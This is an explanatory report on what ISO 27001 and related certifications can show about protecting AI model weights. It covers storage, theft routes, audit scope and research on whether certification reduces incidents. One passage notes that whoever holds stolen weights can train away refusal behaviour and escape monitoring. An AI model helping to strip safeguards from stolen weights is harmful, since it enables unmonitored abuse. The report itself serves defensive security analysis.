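# What security certification can and cannot show about the protection of AI model weights

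## What are frozen model weights, and what does an ISO 27001 certificate attest?

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers that the developer adjusts during training. A language model performs a very long series of arithmetic operations, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. They start out close to random. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch until the output is useful. Once the developer declares a version finished, the weights stop changing and are called frozen. They are stored as files that a server reads into memory to run the model. Anyone with a copy of those files and suitable hardware can run or change the model.

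Developers often cite a certificate to show that they protect the information they hold. The best known is for ISO/IEC 27001, an information security management standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The certificate's relevance to weight theft depends on where the weight files are stored and what the auditor examined before certification.

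### The files and where they sit

The size of a weight file is the number of weights multiplied by the storage each one takes. Developers commonly store a weight as a 16-bit number, which is two bytes, so a model with one trillion weights takes 2 terabytes. At one byte per weight the same model takes 1 terabyte, and at half a byte it takes 500 gigabytes. Rounding the weights to fit in less space loses some accuracy, but a thief can do it as easily as the owner can. The one trillion figure is only an example, because developers of the leading closed models seldom publish the number of weights. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to secure model weights, put the leading models in the terabyte range, based on outside estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, and expected them to grow substantially.

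RAND says the weights' large size helps the defender, since a large transfer is easier to notice and block than a small one. It contrasts the weights with the model's architecture, the plan of how the operations fit together, which is compact enough for an engineer to memorize. But size offers limited protection, because two terabytes of weights would strain a monitored network link but still fit on a single solid-state drive.

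A developer usually has copies of the weights in several places, so inspecting one place does not cover the others. During training, the software saves the weights at intervals so that a hardware fault does not destroy weeks of work. Each of these checkpoints is a complete set of weights, usually with extra bookkeeping data that makes it several times larger than the finished file. The finished version goes into a storage system, with backups, and teams draw on it for testing and further training. Inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, hold further copies. No single chip in use today has the memory for 2 terabytes, so the operator splits the model across a group of chips and runs as many groups as demand requires, often in several data centres. Many of these machines belong to other companies. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page states that the infrastructure serving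 its products runs on cloud providers.

Commercial use also rules out the simplest protection, taking the machines offline. RAND notes that customers expect to reach these models online at any hour, typically through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. An advantage of this arrangement is that customers can use the model without access to its weights. Even among staff, few tasks require unrestricted access to all the weights.

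### What a thief gains

Theft of model weights is harder to remedy than theft of customer records. In both cases the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and nobody can call the copy back. But after losing customer records, a company can reset passwords, reissue cards and warn the people concerned, and much of the information goes stale. Weights have no equivalent of a password reset. Because they are frozen, a stolen copy will work in five years exactly as it works today, and it loses value only as better models appear.

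The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. The developer filters requests and answers, monitors for abuse and can close accounts, but it does this on its own servers, so a stolen copy lacks these protections. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests. That behaviour is stored in the weights, and anyone who holds the files can train it away. RAND judges that abuse "without restrictions or monitoring" becomes eminently feasible once an attacker has the weights. The attacker needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights might reveal.

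Training a model costs far more than generating a response with it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate of under half a cent to generate a thousand tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. These figures describe models from 2023, and both costs have changed since. Training is still far more expensive, and someone who steals the weights avoids that cost entirely.

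Model weights can leave a developer by different routes, which are often all called "theft". In the strict sense, theft means that an outsider gains access without permission and copies the weights. In insider leakage, someone with legitimate access passes them on, for money, out of conviction or under pressure. Accidental exposure involves no ill will, as when an engineer sets the wrong permissions on a storage folder or uploads the wrong file. A state's intelligence service may use all three routes, for example by recruiting an employee or copying files that one exposed by accident. The distinction is still useful because a measure that blocks one route may do nothing about another. Disk encryption, for example, protects the weights if an outsider steals the disk, but it doesn't stop an engineer who holds the key from leaking them.

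By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. A Meta language model leaked in March 2023, and a model from the French developer Mistral leaked in January 2024. Neither leak is known to have involved a break-in. Meta had shared its model with outside researchers, Mistral had given early customers access to its own, and in both cases the files spread from people who had them legitimately. Once the files are public, there is no point in guarding the remaining copies.

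### From scope to Statement of Applicability

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system (ISMS), meaning the policies, responsibilities, records and routines an organisation uses to find its security risks, treat them and review the result. The current edition dates from October 2022. The American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* gives 31 October 2025 as the deadline for certified organisations to move to it from the 2013 edition. According to *ISO 27001* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Bright Defense, the only change to the 2022 edition is a 2024 amendment on climate.

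An organisation first sets the scope of its certification. It works out who has a stake in its security, which of their requirements the system will address, and which sites, departments and services the system will cover. The certifier does not audit anything outside that scope. In the public register of BSI, a British certifier, the entry *Applied Data Science Partners Ltd* gives a London consultancy's scope as the system supporting "the delivery of AI and data science services", with all supporting departments.

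AI developers tend to define the scope of their certificates by the products they sell. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* ties the company's certificate to the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. The longer table in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, adds ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Teachers and the coding assistant Codex, among others. It lists only products and services, not training clusters or weight stores. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, likewise lists its ISO 27001 certification under its commercial products. The servers behind such products load the weights, so part of the environment around the weights may well fall within the scope, but a list of products doesn't show which part.

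The organisation then assesses its risks. It first chooses its own method, which must give comparable results when assessments are repeated. It then identifies what could harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information inside the boundary, names an owner for each risk, and estimates the risk's likelihood and consequences. An AI developer might list the risk that an employee with access to the storage system copies the weights, and rate this as unlikely but severe. The organisation also decides which attackers to take seriously. ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't specify any, whereas each of RAND's security levels is based on a defined attacker.

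For each risk, the organisation then chooses a treatment. It can lower the risk with controls, stop the activity that causes it, share it through a contract or insurance, or accept it. If it chooses controls, it can design them itself or take them from any source, but it must then compare them with Annex A, a reference list in the standard, to check that it has not overlooked any necessary ones. The 2013 edition described Annex A as a comprehensive list. In 2022 the committee changed this to "a list of possible information security controls", and under the notes to the clause an organisation may add others. Annex A is therefore closer to a checklist for catching omissions than to a minimum that every certified organisation meets.

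The annex has 93 controls in four groups:

- 37 organisational controls, among them access control, threat intelligence, supplier security and the use of cloud services
- 8 people controls, such as screening before employment, confidentiality agreements and remote working
- 14 physical controls, from site perimeters and entry to the handling of storage media
- 34 technological controls, including privileged access rights, cryptography, logging, the segregation of networks and data leakage prevention

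The previous edition had 114 controls. According to ANSI, the number fell because 56 of them were merged into 24, though 11 new ones were added, including data leakage prevention and threat intelligence. The titles are deliberately generic so that a hospital and a bank can use the same list. One control covers access to source code, but no title mentions AI models or their weights. A developer has to include the weights itself by listing them in its asset inventory and assessing the risks to them.

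The organisation records these choices in a Statement of Applicability. It lists the controls it considers necessary, explains why it included them, states whether it has implemented them, and justifies leaving out any control in Annex A. A control can therefore be listed as necessary even if it is not yet in place.

In its published *Statement of Applicability (SoA)*, for example, the software firm ISMS Copilot marks 71 of the 93 controls as applicable and implemented, 8 as partly implemented and 14 as not applicable. Thirteen of the exclusions are physical controls, which leaves only one physical control in force. This is probably reasonable for a firm that rents all its computers, since the doors and cables belong to its cloud provider. An AI developer that rents its data centres could argue the same way, and the physical safety of the machines holding its weights would then depend on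 the provider's controls. So two organisations with the same certificate can have very different protections, and a customer can see the difference only in their Statements of Applicability. OpenAI lists such a document on its Trust Portal. The scope line on a certificate often cites the statement by version and date, as the BSI entry does with version 3 of 27 November 2025, so a customer can at least ask for the right one.

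Once the organisation has chosen its controls, it has to run the system and check it. It monitors how well the system performs and carries out internal audits at planned intervals, using auditors it must select for objectivity and impartiality. Top management reviews the findings. If something doesn't meet the requirements, which the standard calls a nonconformity, the organisation corrects it and records what it did.

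### The certification audit

ISO writes the standard, but it does not certify anyone, issue certificates or control those who do (ISO, 2009, note to editors). An organisation that wants a certificate hires a separate company, called a certification body. Certification bodies follow another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a summary from the International Accreditation Service in the United States, describes the certification procedure.

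The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors judge whether the organisation is ready for stage 2. They read its documentation, gather information about the scope and sites, and check that it is planning and carrying out internal audits and management reviews. In stage 2, the auditors evaluate on site whether the system works in practice. They interview a sample of staff and examine a sample of processes and records. Where several sites carry out the same activity, the certification body may visit only some of them if it documents its reasons.

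When auditors find a nonconformity, they record the specific requirement it violates and the evidence for it. They are not allowed to suggest a cause or a remedy, because they would then be auditing their own advice at the next audit. The organisation must correct major nonconformities before it can be certified, but for minor ones it only needs an acceptable plan. If the certification body cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must conduct stage 2 again. People who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate.

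The audit is cooperative. The auditor and client agree on the dates in advance, the client can object to a particular auditor, and a guide from the client normally accompanies each auditor. These arrangements are sensible for a review of management, but they also make the audit very different from a simulated attack.

A certificate lasts three years. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, the first within twelve months of its decision to certify, and a full recertification audit in the third year, before the certificate expires. Some certifiers had been issuing one-year certificates, partly to make sure that clients paid for the next visit. European Accreditation's *Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) disallowed this in March and requires certificates to show when the three-year cycle ends.

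ISO/IEC 27006-1 tightens the general rules for bodies that certify information security. ISO (2024) says it is meant to make certifiers competent, consistent and impartial, because "to trust the certificate, one must trust the certifier". Among other things, it governs the minimum length of an audit. *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification*, from CQI, a British professional institute for quality managers, stresses that auditors have to consider the boundary of the system, the risk assessment, and the links between the organisation's decision about a risk, its treatment plan and its Statement of Applicability. Much of the audit therefore checks whether these parts are consistent with one another. An auditor may well challenge a risk assessment with an obvious gap, but has no fixed level of protection to hold the organisation to.

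Accreditation bodies, usually one to a country, check the certifiers. In the United Kingdom this is UKAS, which assesses certifiers against the new rules, according to its *Transition to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024*. In the United States it is often the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). For example, ANAB accredits Schellman, the auditing firm that issued Anthropic a certificate for a related standard. International agreements make one country's accreditations acceptable in another. The Global Accreditation Cooperation, which replaced two older bodies, has managed those agreements since 1 January 2026. ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* says the old accreditation marks remain valid during the changeover, probably until 2029.

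The accreditation body checks whether the certifier audits properly, and the certifier checks whether the certified organisation manages its risks as the standard requires, but neither re-examines the organisation's security from scratch.

### What the certifier asserts

ISO 27001 certificates are worded more narrowly than people describe them. When Bureau Veritas (2026) renewed the certificate for IBM's cloud infrastructure in August, it declared that the management system "has been audited and found to be in accordance with" the standard. The certificate is valid until 1 October 2029, provided the system continues to operate satisfactorily. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* for the telecommunications company Lumen confirms that Lumen's management system conforms within a stated scope. It adds that the certificate does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services,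 so Lumen cannot use it to call a product "ISO 27001 certified".

In its certificate for the Japanese company Classmethod, EY CertifyPoint (2025) writes that, given the limits of assessment by sampling, the certificate is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the certified organisation. This wording is no doubt partly meant to protect the certifier legally, but it is also consistent with the audit procedure, which requires every audit report to carry a disclaimer that the auditors worked from a sample.

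An ISO 27001 certificate attests that a named certifier audited the management system of a named organisation, within a stated scope, and found that it conformed to ISO/IEC 27001:2022 at the time of the audit. Stage 2 of the audit tests whether the system works, and the rules that IAS summarises require the auditors to reach a conclusion on its effectiveness. Effectiveness means that the organisation can reasonably expect to achieve the objectives it set for itself. If a developer's objective is to keep customers' conversations confidential, the audit bears on that objective. A finding of effectiveness does not mean that the system would withstand a particular attacker or that the organisation has had no incidents.

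Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reproduces ISO's latest published count, which is 96,709 valid ISO 27001 certificates covering 179,877 sites. ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, has about fifteen times as many certificates. Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because, as Bright Defense notes, ISO changed its method for this survey. It previously relied on voluntary returns from certifiers, but this time it took the numbers from a central database of certificates. According to Global STD, ISO 9001 certificates rose by 76 per cent in one year, from 837,978 to 1,474,118. The new method probably explains this rise better than a surge in certification does.

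### SOC 2, FedRAMP and ISO/IEC 42001

AI developers usually list ISO 27001 beside other credentials, which differ from it in kind.

| Credential | What it is | Who issues it | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Certificate that an information security management system conforms to the standard | Accredited certification body | Three years, with yearly surveillance |
| SOC 2 | Auditor's report on a service provider's controls | Independent accounting firm | Type I: a single date. Type II: a stretch of months |
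| FedRAMP | US government authorisation of a cloud service for federal use | US government, after an assessment | Continuing, with regular monitoring |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certificate that an AI management system conforms to the standard | Accredited certification body | Three years, with yearly surveillance |

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a reporting scheme of the American accountancy profession. In a SOC 2 report, the auditor judges controls against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. A Type II report covers how the controls operated over time and describes the auditor's tests and their results, including exceptions, so it can be much more informative than a certificate of a few pages. The most recent Type II report on OpenAI's portal runs from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 and addresses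 security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, but not processing integrity. OpenAI makes the report available only to authenticated users of the portal, so the public cannot check its contents.

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, decides which cloud services US agencies may use. Its levels, Low, Moderate and High, reflect how much harm would follow if the government's information in the service were compromised, and higher levels require more controls. OpenAI offers separate government versions of ChatGPT and its API, and lists both at Low and Moderate. The level therefore reflects how sensitive an agency's data in one service is, not how well the model it runs on is protected.

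ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard most likely to mislead a reader looking for evidence about weights. It sets requirements for an AI management system. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the purpose of such a system as the responsible, ethical and effective use of AI. OpenAI says its system under this standard covers its "consumer and business AI products and models", whereas the company's description of its ISO 27001 certificate does not include the word "models". But ISO/IEC 42001 is about how a company governs the AI it builds and supplies, from assessing its effects on people to assigning responsibility for it. The secrecy of a weight file can come up as one risk among many, and the company again decides how much importance to give it.

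## Do certified organisations suffer fewer incidents?

The most direct test would be to count security incidents over several years in a large group of comparable organisations, some with an ISO 27001 certificate and some without. Researchers have mostly asked other questions about the certificate. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, 2026) reviews the earlier empirical work, most of which is about why companies seek certification and what makes it difficult. None of the studies it describes compares incident rates, though a few measure how share prices react to certification.

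The evidence is therefore indirect. Some of it concerns certificates but lacks a good measure of incidents. The best evidence does measure incidents, but it is about security controls, which a company can adopt with or without a certificate.

### What certified companies report

Certifiers often survey their own clients. QMS's *Benefits of ISO 27001 certification* cites a 2023 client survey in which 63 per cent reported fewer cyber threats since they became certified, and 92 per cent said their business felt more secure. QMS does not give the number of respondents, or any figure for uncertified companies over the same period. Without that comparison, the reported fall in threats could have causes other than certification. For instance, a company that sought certification after an unusually bad year would probably have had a better one next year anyway. Threats are also an odd measure, because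 criminals send phishing emails to certified and uncertified companies alike. Perhaps the most believable figure is the 94 per cent who said certification had helped them win at least one tender, since a company usually knows what a tender required.

Mirtsch, Blind and colleagues (2021) ran a more careful survey, reported in *Information security management in ICT and non-ICT sector companies*. They searched company websites and a public database and identified 806 certified German companies. They phoned these companies in early 2020, sent the questionnaire to 195 and received 125 valid responses, or 15.5 per cent of the original group. This is a low rate, but earlier surveys had included at most 25 certified companies. About three quarters of the respondents had fewer than 250 employees. The questionnaire was aimed at the person responsible for information security, who rated statements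 from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Respondents agreed that certification had made employees more aware of security (4.35 on average), had increased information security (4.24) and had reduced the risk of incidents (4.03). They were much less convinced that it had lowered the internal costs of incidents (2.56) and mostly denied that it had lowered their insurance premiums (1.84).

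The rating of 4.03 is an opinion about risk, and the survey did not collect incident counts to check it against. The respondents were also probably grading their own work, since whoever is responsible for information security usually runs the management system too. Companies that had most wanted to prevent incidents also reported the most prevention, and motives accounted for about a third of the variation in the answers. Perhaps companies that take the standard seriously get more out of it, but people also tend to see the results they hoped for.

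The answer on insurance is more interesting, because insurers pay for incidents and keep records of them. If a certificate reliably predicted fewer claims, some insurers would probably offer a discount for it. There are good reasons for caution, though. Only 96 of the 125 companies answered the question, and some of those may have had no cyber insurance. An insurer may also set its price from its own questionnaire about specific controls, in which case certification could have improved a company's answers, and so lowered its premium, without the company noticing the connection.

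### Certified companies among large breaches

PECB, a company that sells ISO 27001 training, audits and certification, looked at companies that had suffered large data breaches in the mid-2010s and reports that none of them was certified at the time. It concludes that companies should get certified to reduce or even eliminate breaches. PECB also claims that the breached companies either had no information security management system or did not implement it properly. Yet it concedes that some had adopted the standard's requirements without an independent audit, and says this makes it impossible to determine how well they complied.

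A list of breached companies may include no certified ones simply because few companies are certified. By PECB's figures, there were 22,349 certified companies worldwide in 2013 and 1,623 more a year later. Suppose a list contains 20 breached companies and certification makes no difference to the risk of a breach. If 1 per cent of comparable companies are certified, the chance that the list includes no certified company is 82 per cent (0.99^20). If 10 per cent are certified, the chance is 12 per cent. If 36 per cent are certified, it is about 1 in 7,500, so a count of zero would be strong evidence that certified companies suffer fewer breaches.

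The 36 per cent figure comes from Özmen and colleagues, who examined the websites of 97 large information and communication technology companies in Finland and found that 35 were certified. That share describes one sector in one country in the 2020s, so it is not a suitable baseline for, say, American retailers ten years earlier. A useful comparison group has to resemble the breached companies in size, industry, country and period.

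*A meta-analytical evaluation of ISO 27001's control domains and their measurable impact* (Pandey, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from LUT University in Finland, extends the approach to 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. It compares the certified and uncertified organisations in that sample and identifies access control, operations security and supplier relations as the areas of ISO 27001 most relevant to preventing breaches. This helps in deciding where to look for weaknesses, but it cannot show how much certification lowers the risk, because a sample of breaches leaves out every organisation that avoided one.

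To turn such a count into a risk, one needs two shares. Let *b* be the share of breached organisations that hold a certificate, and *c* the share of all comparable organisations that do. The risk of a certified organisation, relative to an uncertified one, is then

*b*(1 − *c*) / *c*(1 − *b*),

where the whole of *c*(1 − *b*) is the divisor. Imagine that 8 of 40 breached organisations were certified, so that *b* is 20 per cent. If 36 per cent of comparable organisations are certified, certified organisations have less than half the risk of the others (0.44). If only 10 per cent are, they have more than twice the risk (2.25). The same 8 breaches can therefore support opposite conclusions.

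Even when both shares are known, researchers must decide which organisations count as certified. Of the 125 companies in the German survey, 54 had certified the whole organisation and 61 only their IT. If an attacker gets in through a department outside the certificate's scope, researchers may disagree about whether to count this as the breach of a certified company.

### Share prices after certification

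Other researchers have studied what happens to a company's share price when the company is certified. They first estimate how the share normally moves with the market, usually from the previous year's data. They then subtract the movement this predicts from the actual movement in the days around certification, and call the difference the abnormal return. For example, Malliouris and Simpson (2019), in *The stock market impact of information security investments*, examined the renewal of a security certificate by a subsidiary of the British outsourcing company Capita on 6 December 2017. Their model predicted that Capita's shares would rise by 0.039 per cent that day, but they rose by 0.787 per cent, an abnormal return of 0.748 per cent. One such figure means little because share prices move for many reasons, but the other reasons should roughly cancel out when returns are averaged across many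 companies.

The results are mixed. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* (Deane, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) studied 111 public announcements of ISO 27001 certification and found a statistically significant positive market reaction. According to Malliouris and Simpson, these were US announcements from 2005 to 2015, and the average abnormal return was 0.72 per cent over the day of the announcement and the day before. Two smaller studies summarised by Mirtsch and colleagues, of 32 and 25 companies, found no significant effect.

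Malliouris and Simpson found a negative share-price reaction to certification. They studied 76 ISO 27001 certifications of listed companies in more than 20 countries, taken from the register of the Australian and New Zealand accreditation body. From three trading days before certification to two days after it, the companies' shares returned an average of 1.17 percentage points less than predicted, and about 70 per cent of the returns were below the prediction. The result held when they limited the influence of extreme cases.

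They also studied 145 certifications under Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, and found an average gain of 1.06 per cent over the same six days. The result is weaker than this average suggests, because the median gain was only 0.20 per cent and the average fell to 0.30 per cent once the researchers limited the extreme cases. About 54 per cent of the returns were positive, hardly more than would be expected by chance.

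Malliouris and Simpson suggest that investors expected ISO 27001 to cost more than it would save. Cost alone may not explain a fall of 1.17 per cent, which is €11.7 million for a company worth €1 billion. Özmen and colleagues cite certification expenses of more than €50,000 without giving an upper limit, and new controls can add a great deal to that. But 58 of the 76 certificates belonged to subsidiaries rather than the parent company, which makes a cost in the millions less likely. Malliouris and Simpson also offer other explanations, such as investors taking certification as a hint of an undisclosed breach. It is also unclear how many investors noticed these certificates, because the negative result is based on dates in a register, whereas Deane and colleagues used announcements in the news.

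Even if the studies agreed, they would measure what investors believe about a company's future profits, which depend only partly on incidents. Certification can raise profits by winning customers, so a certificate that buyers ask for can raise a share price even if it prevents no incidents. In the German survey, technology companies rated customer demand as a stronger motive for certification (4.37) than preventing incidents (4.07). Cyber Essentials is mandatory for many British government contracts, and Malliouris and Simpson think this may explain why investors welcomed it. They point to the security contractor G4S, which depends heavily on government work and whose shares gained 2.08 per cent on average around its certifications.

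### Cyber Essentials and American hospitals

Cyber Essentials prescribes controls, whereas ISO 27001 lets an organisation choose its own. To be certified, an organisation must meet requirements in five technical areas (firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection and the installation of security updates) and renew its certificate every year. Under the more demanding version, Cyber Essentials Plus, a certification body verifies the controls. Researchers therefore start with a much clearer idea of what a certified organisation has in place than they do with ISO 27001.

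*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) describes a 2019 study in which Such and colleagues estimated on paper how much protection Cyber Essentials gives. They invented four companies with their networks and drew 200 known software vulnerabilities at random from a list of ten thousand. Of these, 137 could have affected at least one company, and the Cyber Essentials controls fully or partly mitigated 98.5 per cent of the 137.

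Woods and Seymour expect the real protection to be well below that. The study assumed that companies install updates promptly, which they often fail to do. It also picked vulnerabilities at random, whereas attackers pick those that give them the best return for their effort. Only about 5 per cent of known vulnerabilities are ever exploited, so the results may be very different for the ones criminals use. And since the companies were imaginary, the study tested the list of controls under good conditions and could not test whether certified organisations follow it.

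Studies of American hospitals use data on real breaches, though they examine security investment, not certification. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, summarises two of them. Angst and colleagues found in 2017 that hospitals which invested more in security were more likely to have had a breach. Kwon and Johnson got a more encouraging result in 2014 by separating investments made before any breach from those made afterwards. They modelled how long each hospital went without a breach and found that early investors were less likely to suffer one later.

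These findings suggest that timing is part of the explanation. A breach often leads a hospital to spend money on security, so a researcher who ignores the dates will find that spending and breaches go together. The same could happen with certificates. The German companies mostly denied seeking certification in response to a specific incident (1.34 on the scale of 5), but they might be reluctant to admit to one.

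### The survey of Israeli companies

Gandal and colleagues addressed the timing problem with far better data than any study of certificates had used. Israel's statistics bureau and its National Cyber Directorate surveyed private companies with more than 10 employees between July 2020 and March 2021. They excluded agriculture, finance, education and health because other authorities regulate those sectors. Companies had to respond, and 2,020 of the 2,500 did. They reported which of 20 security controls they used and whether they had needed to handle a cyberattack in the past 12 months. None of the questions the researchers used were about ISO 27001.

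The analysis covers the 993 companies that knew of a directive on cyber defence that the National Cyber Directorate had issued in June 2017. On average they used 15 of the 20 controls, and 46 per cent had handled an attack. The researchers also looked separately at six basic controls:

- a strong password policy
- up-to-date systems
- two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password
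- software that detects malware on computers and servers
- no programs that the manufacturer has stopped supporting
- encryption of data, files and email

In the uncorrected data, companies with more security controls suffer more attacks. After allowing for size, industry and use of the internet, each additional control is associated with a 2.3 percentage point rise in the estimated chance of an attack, and having all six basic controls is associated with a 9.5 point rise. This is not because controls attract attacks, but because companies that expect attacks adopt more controls and companies that have been attacked add more afterwards. The survey recorded only the controls in place when companies answered, so it cannot show whether they were adopted before or after an attack.

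To correct for this, the researchers needed an instrumental variable, which here means something that led some companies to adopt controls earlier but had no other connection with attacks. They used whether a company said it had fully implemented the 2017 directive, as 384 of the 993 did. The directive came out at least a year and a half before the period in which the survey counted attacks, so these companies had probably adopted many of their controls before that period began.

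With other characteristics held equal, companies that had implemented the directive used an average of 1.24 more controls than the rest and were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six basic ones. They were also less likely to have been attacked (42 per cent against 49 per cent), and the difference is about 5.8 points in the full model. If the controls are the only reason for that difference, each additional control reduced the likelihood of an attack by about 4.7 points (5.8 divided by 1.24), and having all six basic controls reduced it by about 38 points (5.8 divided by 0.154).

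| Change in security | Uncorrected estimate | Corrected estimate | 95 per cent interval of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more control out of 20 | +2.3 points | −4.7 points | −10.2 to +0.8 |
| All six basic controls | +9.5 points | −37.9 points | −81.2 to +5.4 |

The study's best-known result comes from the lower row. For large, high-revenue companies that sell online and use cloud services, adopting all six basic controls cuts the estimated chance of having to handle an attack from 80 to 42 per cent. Going from 13 to 18 controls cuts it from 81 to 58 per cent.

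These numbers are much less certain than they sound. The intervals calculated from the published standard errors both include zero, and the p-value is 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Gandal and colleagues call the result significant, and it does pass a one-sided test for a reduction. The model also subtracts the same 38 percentage points from every company's chance of an attack. A small company with none of the features that attract attackers starts at about 26 per cent, so its chance would become negative. I think the direction of the effect is better supported than its size, and most statisticians would probably agree.

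The correction also depends on the assumption that implementing the directive affected attacks only through the listed controls. The directive is more than 140 pages long, and the researchers do not believe that every company which claimed to have implemented it followed it in detail. They treat the claim as a sign of vigilance. But a vigilant company probably also installs updates faster and reads its alerts, and the model's estimate for the number of controls would then include the effect of those habits. Among companies that had all six basic controls, 47 per cent of those that had implemented the directive handled an attack, against 65 per cent of the others. The researchers attribute this gap to timing, since the others may have added their controls after an attack, but the same gap would appear if vigilant companies ran the same controls better.

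Some companies may also have implemented the directive because of an attack, which would create an error in the opposite direction by making the controls look less effective than they are. For this reason the researchers consider their estimate conservative, but nobody knows which of the two errors is larger.

The survey question covered attempted attacks as well as successful ones, according to the later version of the study. In an earlier version, Gandal, Moore and colleagues (2022) had assumed that a company "handles" only attacks that succeed. Only about 10 per cent of the companies that had handled an attack reported any harm, though many may have been unable to estimate it. A reduction in such incidents is welcome, but it does not necessarily mean fewer serious thefts.

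ISO 27001 certification would prevent incidents if it led companies to adopt more controls and if more controls prevented incidents. Gandal and colleagues provide evidence only for the second step. For the first, they cite a 2022 study by Toftegaard of certified grid operators in Norway, which found mixed effects on technical security. If vigilance matters more than the number of controls, a certificate might be a good sign, because a management system is supposed to make an organisation vigilant. It would be a less reliable sign for companies that certify mainly because their customers demand it.

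### Which controls have evidence behind them

The Israeli study treats all controls as equal, which they are not. Woods and Seymour tried to rank them. They collected 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities, that compared the security measures of real organisations with outcomes such as insurance claims, ransomware or infected devices. The studies measured things too different to average, so Woods and Seymour looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top. They discuss results for controls and procedures, but none for an ISO 27001 certificate.

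The strongest predictor of incidents was the attack surface, meaning everything in an organisation's systems that an outsider can reach and try to exploit. Part of this surface reflects the organisation's size. In one study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse of their networks, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 per cent. An organisation can reduce the rest of its attack surface by hardening its systems, for example by closing network connections it does not need. The insurance broker Marsh found that organisations that used hardening techniques were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. The next best control in its study was tighter management of administrators' accounts, and organisations that used it were 2.92 times less likely to make a claim.

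Company size is a particular problem for any comparison of certified and uncertified companies. Mirtsch and colleagues report from their earlier work that larger German companies are more likely to be certified. Since larger companies also suffer more incidents, certified companies could have more incidents than uncertified ones even if certification reduced incidents at every company that had it.

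How quickly an organisation installs security updates came second. The insurer Coalition found that policyholders with one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33 per cent more likely to make a claim, and those using software the manufacturer no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely.

A study of Microsoft accounts found that multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, reduced the risk of compromise by 99 per cent. But in Marsh's comparison of whole organisations, it had the smallest effect of all the controls tested, a factor of 1.44. Woods and Seymour suspect that organisations introduce it unevenly, so attackers find an account without it. A control that works well against ordinary criminals may also do noticeably worse against someone who has chosen a particular victim. A study of Google accounts found that confirming a login on a device stopped 94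 per cent of phishing attacks but only 76 per cent of targeted ones.

Most of these studies report correlations, which can be misleading. In one of them, 69 per cent of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without it. Multi-factor authentication does not restore encrypted files, so the likely explanation is that organisations that have introduced it are better run in general and recover more easily. An ISO 27001 certificate could also be a marker of a well-run organisation. That might be enough for a customer choosing between two suppliers, but it would not tell a developer whether getting certified would make its own systems safer.

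The industry studies are also weakened by their source, because the companies that publish them sell insurance or security products, and none of the studies went through ordinary academic peer review. Woods and Seymour find it somewhat reassuring that the most effective measures were routine work that is hard to sell. They conclude that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. A Statement of Applicability mainly records whether the organisation has each control. The auditor's sampling in stage 2 can reveal something about how controls are implemented, but the certificate does not report what the auditor found.

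For model weights, the most serious gap in the evidence is that many of the studies rely on scans from the internet, which detect outdated servers and open connections but not the controls inside a network. Woods and Seymour therefore warn against treating a lack of findings about a control as a sign that it doesn't work. The controls inside a network determine whether an employee can copy a 2-terabyte file from a storage system and whether anyone would notice.

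## Why is the effect of certification hard to measure?

Comparing certified firms with uncertified ones can mislead even a researcher who counts every incident correctly. Attackers are far more interested in some firms than in others, and the firms that interest them most may also be the most eager to get certified. In *SoK*, a paper that organises earlier research on cyber risk, Woods and Böhme (2021) proposed a causal model that shows where such comparisons go wrong.

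### Threat, exposure and security

The model uses three factors to explain the harm a firm suffers. Threat is the level of hostile activity the firm faces. Exposure covers the ways into its systems and the things in them worth attacking. Security is what the firm does to stop attacks or limit the damage. *More Security, less Harm?* (von Skarczinski, Dreissigacker and Teuteberg, 2022) applied the model to German firms. According to the paper, threat is the only factor that must be present for harm to occur, so even a careless firm suffers no harm if nobody attacks it. Exposure amplifies the effect of threat, and security reduces it.

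Suppose a bank faces 100 serious attacks a year and stops 98 of them, while a bakery faces two and stops one. The bank has two incidents a year and the bakery has one. Anyone who judged security by the number of incidents would wrongly conclude that the bakery's was better.

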